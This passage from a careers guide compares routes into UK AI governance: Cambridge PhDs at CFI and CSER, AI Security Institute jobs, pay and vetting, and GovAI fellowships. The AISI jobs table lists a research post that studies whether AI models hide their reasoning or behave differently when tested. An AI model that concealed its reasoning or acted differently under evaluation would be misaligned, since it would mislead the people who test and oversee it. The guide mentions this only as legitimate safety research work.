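CFI's PhD in AI and Society is the closest match to AI governance at Cambridge. In December 2024 CFI was still only considering a PhD programme, but the university is now taking applications for October 2027. It suggests topics such as the EU AI Act, the work of safety institutes, and liability for AI agents. Applicants can come from law, political science, philosophy or a technical field, and do not need a master's degree, so the PhD is open to many people whom Oxford's TAIG programme would reject. However, TAIG funds all its students,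 whereas Cambridge applicants have to find a scholarship. The funding deadline is 8 December 2026, although applications stay open until 4 May 2027.

CSER's PhD in Global Risk and Resilience takes three to four years full-time or up to seven part-time. The thesis can be on AI governance if it deals with catastrophic risk. Applicants coming from a Cambridge master's normally need a pass in a research MPhil or a distinction in a taught one, but Cambridge may consider people with exceptional experience who fall short of this. Applications to start in October 2027 close on 8 December 2026. Students can also start in January 2028 if they apply by 30 September 2027, or in April 2028 if they apply by 13 January 2028. Anyone who needs a scholarship may want to check whether it covers these later starts.

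On either PhD, students must pass a review, normally at the end of the first year, and submit a thesis of up to 80,000 words. CSER expects its students to attend a weekly seminar on work in progress. CFI students meet their supervisor at least twice a term, so applicants may want to ask prospective supervisors how often they meet their students. CFI students who need a visa must also get clearance under ATAS, a government scheme that vets people who want to study sensitive technical subjects.

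CHIA offers a separate PhD in Human-Inspired AI. Students on all three doctorates share some seminars, so those at one centre still have contact with the others.

### Fellowships outside the university

Some AI programmes in Cambridge are not part of the university. An independent nonprofit runs the ERA Fellowship, a short research programme for people starting out in AI safety and governance. Fellows apply directly to ERA and do not become Cambridge students or employees. A local network of students and professionals also runs introductory courses and does some policy research. Either could help someone produce a first piece of work to send with an application to CSER or CFI.

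### How secure the centres are

CSER has looked the less secure of the two. In late 2024 its director, Matthew Connelly, was leaving for Columbia University, and the centre advertised for a replacement on a one-year contract. The *Director (Fixed term)* advert said this would allow time to make the case for a permanent post, on condition that the new MPhil succeeded. The director would also have to help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University", which suggests that CSER's future was not assured.

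Amadae was still director in May 2026, more than a year after the interim post was due to start, but it is unclear whether the directorship has become permanent. The MPhil is recruiting for 2027.

ITH as a whole has also been growing. It announced six new faculty members in 2025, two at each centre, whereas FHI could hardly hire anyone in its last years. CFI advertised its job in the social science of AI, now held by Lucius Caviola, as permanent, but the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* offered fixed-term contracts. In May 2026, ITH's staff page included only three of the six newcomers, and neither of the two from CSER. The page was probably incomplete, since it listed just two CSER academics in total. Applicants can check CSER's own team page to see who is there.

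CFI has more permanent teaching posts and more students, but its founding grant must be near its end. The Leverhulme Trust gave it £10 million, according to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), Ó hÉigeartaigh described the money as funding for a ten-year centre. CFI has been doing research since 2016, so the grant would end in about 2026 unless the trust has extended it. It is unclear what will replace the grant.

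Fees may partly replace a grant that averaged £1 million a year. The MSt alone takes around 65 students per cohort. But CFI probably won't receive all the fee income, because it runs the course with the university's continuing education department, and teaching that many people costs money. Fees are also more likely to support lecturers than researchers who do no teaching. Anyone offered a research-only post at CFI should ask whether it depends on Leverhulme money and, if so, when that money runs out.

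## What these posts lead to in Whitehall, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere

The AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's main employer of AI safety researchers. It tests advanced AI models, often before their release, studies how to make them safer, and reports its findings to ministers and allied governments. According to *Director AISI*, its June 2026 advertisement for a new director, it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. It has about 20 times as many staff as AIGI.

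AISI mostly wants researchers who can run experiments on AI models. A lawyer or political scientist will find few research jobs there, and may do better with a policy job elsewhere in Whitehall (the departments of central government).

### Where the government's AI jobs are

AISI and the main AI policy teams belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the Prime Minister broke it up in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. A new AI Taskforce, in an office serving the Prime Minister and Cabinet, leads the overall strategy. Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, heads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

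The Cabinet Office is therefore the place to start for anyone who wanted a DSIT job in AI policy. Some related jobs are now in the culture department, which took over online safety, and the business department, which took over science. Adverts from before the change, and a few from after it, still name DSIT.

Policy officials mainly advise ministers on what they could do. They also consult companies and other departments, and turn decisions into guidance or law. They use research but rarely have time to do any. AISI's researchers design studies and write up the results, while its strategy and delivery staff do work closer to a policy official's.

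### What AISI hires for

The table compares three AISI job adverts from 2026. The research post has closed and the other two may also have closed, but their adverts still show what AISI offers.

| Job | Pay | Work | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist or engineer, model transparency | £65,000 to £145,000; £85,000 to £95,000 expected for this post | Studying whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently under test | Experience with large language models and a public record of good work |
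| Strategy and delivery adviser, societal impacts | £44,620 to £52,090 | Running research projects and briefing officials, without doing the research | No particular CV |
| Strategy associate | £47,355 to £52,090 | Strategic projects, papers for AISI's leaders and briefings for ministers | Strategy consulting or an organisation's central strategy team |

AISI did not require a PhD for its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post. Candidates could point to publications, blog posts or other public work. They had to be able to direct AI agents and check their output. Selection had up to six stages, including a technical assessment and a research interview.

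The AI Security Institute (AISI) treated knowledge of AI governance as desirable but not essential for its *Strategy Associate* job. It put more weight on breaking down vague problems and managing senior people. For *Strategy Lead*, it wanted a "seasoned Whitehall operator". A new postdoc would struggle to show either kind of experience. The *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* job is more accessible, but AISI discourages people who want to do research themselves from applying.

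Nationality matters more for non-technical candidates. According to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. Commonwealth citizens also need the right to work in the UK, and AISI could not sponsor a visa for the strategy associate role. An American political scientist who has just finished a doctorate at Oxford would probably be ineligible for a non-technical post.

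All three jobs require a basic identity and criminal record check. The associate also needed a counter-terrorist check, and for the other two jobs AISI strongly preferred candidates who were eligible for one. AISI advises that this check usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK. The highest level of vetting usually requires ten.

Contract length is harder to establish. AISI did not state one for the research post, and a jobs site listed a similar job, *Strategy and Delivery Adviser*, as temporary. Candidates should ask how long the post lasts before they give up a university contract with a known end date.

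AISI also doesn't always have suitable vacancies. In autumn 2026 its job board had eight listings, four of which only invited expressions of interest. None of the eight was for research in law or politics.

### How people and money move between universities and government

The simplest route is to apply. Civil service jobs normally go through open competition, but AISI has had some freedom to hire specialists without it. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI told the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, in 2024 that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission let AISI appoint a small number without open competition, provided the jobs fitted agreed types and candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews, and later raised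 the limit.

A researcher with rare technical skills may therefore join AISI without waiting for an ordinary competition. The commission describes these exceptions as a way to bring in skills "for a fixed period", so they may not lead to a permanent job.

AISI also takes people on secondment, a temporary move after which they can return to their original employer. It warns that secondees' benefits may differ from those of its own staff, but doesn't publish standard terms. Secondment suits a permanent academic better than a postdoc. A postdoc with eight months left on a contract may have little or no time left when they return, unless the university agrees to pause the contract during the secondment.

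Some people hold both government and university posts. Henry de Zoete runs AISI and is a visiting fellow at AIGI, according to his government biography, *Henry De Zoete*. This kind of arrangement gives a centre a senior contact, but it doesn't create a job for a junior researcher.

Government money can create research posts. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams around the world for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The average of about £450,000 per team is enough to employ a postdoc for several years if most of it goes on salaries. The published total does not show how much went to Oxford or Cambridge. Applicants interested in this work can ask a prospective supervisor whether the group has a grant that pays for new staff.

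Parliament offers a smaller opportunity. Select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who investigate particular subjects, publish calls for written evidence that anyone can answer. Submitting evidence is good practice in writing for policymakers and produces a public document to cite, but committees rarely have jobs for contributors.

Conferences can also bring junior researchers into contact with officials. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) ran a workshop on technical AI governance in Vancouver, where Cozmin Ududec of AISI and Lucilla Sioli, head of the EU's AI Office, spoke. AIGI accepted 64 of 80 submissions for posters, a far higher rate than for most job applications, and the work can come from anywhere.

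### Cambridge's policy network and Evidence Exchange

Cambridge has a separate organisation, the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), that introduces policymakers to researchers. Its policy fellows include senior officials. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became a CSaP policy fellow in the August before he joined AISI as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

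Beaumont had worked in government since 2007, so the fellowship is unlikely to explain his appointment. Cambridge researchers benefit from the chance to meet people like him. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists 18 people connected with CSER, including Ó hÉigeartaigh. The list is partly out of date, and many of the people on it work on subjects other than AI.

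CSaP and CSER also work together on Evidence Exchange, a scheme funded by UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. Many universities already offer policymakers ways to learn from researchers or spend time with them, but these opportunities can be hard to find. Evidence Exchange brings universities and research organisations together to make the opportunities more visible and better connected. It also aims to develop new ways for civil servants and other public servants to use research.

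The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* describes CSER's post on the scheme as a mixture of research, training courses, workshops and building partnerships, under Alexandru Marcoci. The post focuses on local councils and combined authorities, which are groups of councils that share powers over things like transport. The contract runs to 31 July 2029, about three years, which is long for a junior research post.

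The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) required a PhD for the higher pay scale, but someone still waiting for the degree could start as a research assistant. Candidates needed experience working with people outside their research group, such as partners or policymakers. Expertise in risk or in the social effects of technologies like AI was only desirable. The listing also called for a writing sample of up to 10,000 words that explained complex ideas clearly.

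This would be good training for a career connecting research with government. It would be less useful for someone who wants to become an expert on AI regulation, since most of the contacts would be in local government, which has little say over how companies build AI models.

### Where some careers have led

De Zoete has moved from government to Oxford and back. He was a special adviser in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013 and sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020 to 2024. As the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, he led the work to set up AISI and the Bletchley Park summit. He left that job in July 2024, and the Oxford Martin School lists him as a senior adviser and visiting fellow at AIGI (*Henry de Zoete*). He returned to government in March 2026 as an adviser in DSIT, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his appointment as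 AISI's director that August.

Oxford may have helped de Zoete stay close to the subject between government jobs. It didn't get him into government in the first place.

Jade Leung led the governance team at the AI company OpenAI before helping to set up AISI, where she became chief technology officer. She was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She would become AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The announcement does not mention her education or any earlier university research, so it is not evidence of whether either helped her.

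Yarin Gal is an established academic who took a senior role in government. AISI's careers page describes him as its former research director, and his Oxford group was recruiting in August 2026, so he clearly still had an academic base after AISI. But he was already a professor with his own research group and reputation, which a postdoc can't count on.

Nate Burnikell, by contrast, became a director of AISI through a series of urgent government projects, few of which had anything to do with AI. According to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he worked on the Covid-19 taskforce, on supply chains and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees. He then became head of safety in the taskforce that preceded AISI, and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams. By 30 November 2026 he and de Zoete were AISI's two directors, according to their signatures on *Letter to Prime Minister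 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

None of these four people moved directly from a junior university post into government. Others may well have done so, but the careers of the best-known people at AISI are poor evidence for it.

### Two years at Oxford, AISI or GovAI

Suppose someone with a new technical doctorate could choose between the junior AI verification post at Oxford, on AIGI's autumn 2026 salary; the model transparency job at AISI, at the level AISI expected to fill; and a fellowship at the nonprofit GovAI, followed by a job there.

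GovAI runs its three-month fellowship twice a year in London, for 40 to 50 people at a time. Fellows choose a project in the first two weeks and spend the next ten on it, with a supervisor. They can do traditional research or something more practical. GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* gives the acceptance rate as 0.5%. At that rate, about 9,000 people would have to apply to fill a group of 45.

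This example uses the research manager post, which closed on 15 February 2026 and paid £75,000 to £95,000. The figures below are before tax and assume no pay rises.

| | Junior Oxford postdoc | AISI researcher | GovAI fellowship, then a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay over two years | £80,356 to £97,400 | £170,000 to £190,000 | £131,250 to £166,250 for 21 months, plus any fellowship stipend |
| Freedom to publish | Academic papers are part of the job | Opportunities to publish, but confidential material probably stays inside | Fellows choose their project; the later job is mainly managing others' research |
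| Access to models | Public models, unless a partner offers more | Several leading models before release | Public models, unless a partner offers more |
| Access to officials | Through events, reports and supervisors | Every day | Through speakers, supervisors and former fellows |
| What there is to show | Papers, policy reports and experience of supervising | Tests or tools, some publications and experience inside government | A finished project, a reference and 21 months of management |

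AISI pays roughly twice as much as Oxford. Its salaries consist of a civil service base and a "technical talent allowance", and the employer contributes 28.97% of only the base to the pension. At the expected level, the base is £44,195, so the contribution is about £12,800 a year.

The allowance accounts for almost all of the gap. A strategy and delivery adviser at AISI, who gets no allowance, would earn £89,240 to £104,180 over two years. The bottom of that range is £8,884 more than the Oxford postdoc would earn. A social scientist who turns down AISI for Oxford therefore gives up much less money than an engineer does, and gets to keep doing research.

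The GovAI figure is optimistic because it holds only if the person wins a fellowship, starts a well-paid job the day after it ends and is willing to manage about 15 fellows at a time. A fellow who took the junior Oxford post instead would earn £70,312 to £85,225 over the same 21 months.

AISI's access to models is its greatest attraction for many researchers. The model transparency team can study records of how models from several companies reason, which few academics could obtain. But AISI has no legal power to demand this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that it depends on the companies' goodwill and has been under threat. A researcher whose project needs unreleased models could lose access to them before finishing it.

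### Is a university post a good way into government?

A postdoc at Oxford or Cambridge can be a useful route into the AI Security Institute (AISI), particularly for technical researchers. AISI wants candidates with public work, and a postdoc gives them time to produce it. A well-connected supervisor can introduce a junior colleague to officials who would not reply to a stranger. Two years in Oxford or Cambridge would also normally meet the residence condition for a counter-terrorist check, which could matter a lot to someone arriving from abroad.

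But most of these advantages are available elsewhere. AISI accepts blog posts and other public work as well as papers, and someone who already has a strong record gains little by waiting two years to apply. University contracts are short and hiring can be slow, as FHI's staff found, while AISI has at least persuaded the regulator to let it hire faster.

The case is weaker still for policy jobs. AISI has asked for consulting or Whitehall experience when hiring for its strategy roles, and academic publications are no substitute. Someone who mainly wants to advise ministers would probably learn more from two years as a junior official, even in a department that doesn't work on AI. Burnikell's career suggests that starting this way needn't rule out AI work later.

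It is impossible to say how often the university route works, because official websites carry biographies of former researchers who got senior government jobs but not of those who applied and failed. If four former postdocs work at AISI, they could be four of five applicants or four of a hundred. People who win posts at Oxford may also have been likely to do well without them.

There don't appear to be any published figures on where people go after AIGI, CSER or CFI. Former GovAI fellows have gone on to government, AI companies, think tanks and universities, but GovAI does not say how many went to each. About 90% said they were very likely to recommend the fellowship, and in the latest survey of former fellows, respondents estimated that their time at GovAI had raised their future impact on AI governance by around 40%. But a survey of people who got in can't show what they would have achieved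 otherwise, especially when so few applicants were accepted.

An applicant can get better evidence by asking a centre about everyone who left in the past three years, including those who went into unrelated work or are still looking, rather than only the most successful. The applicant can also ask how long each person took to find their next job and whether anyone at the centre helped.
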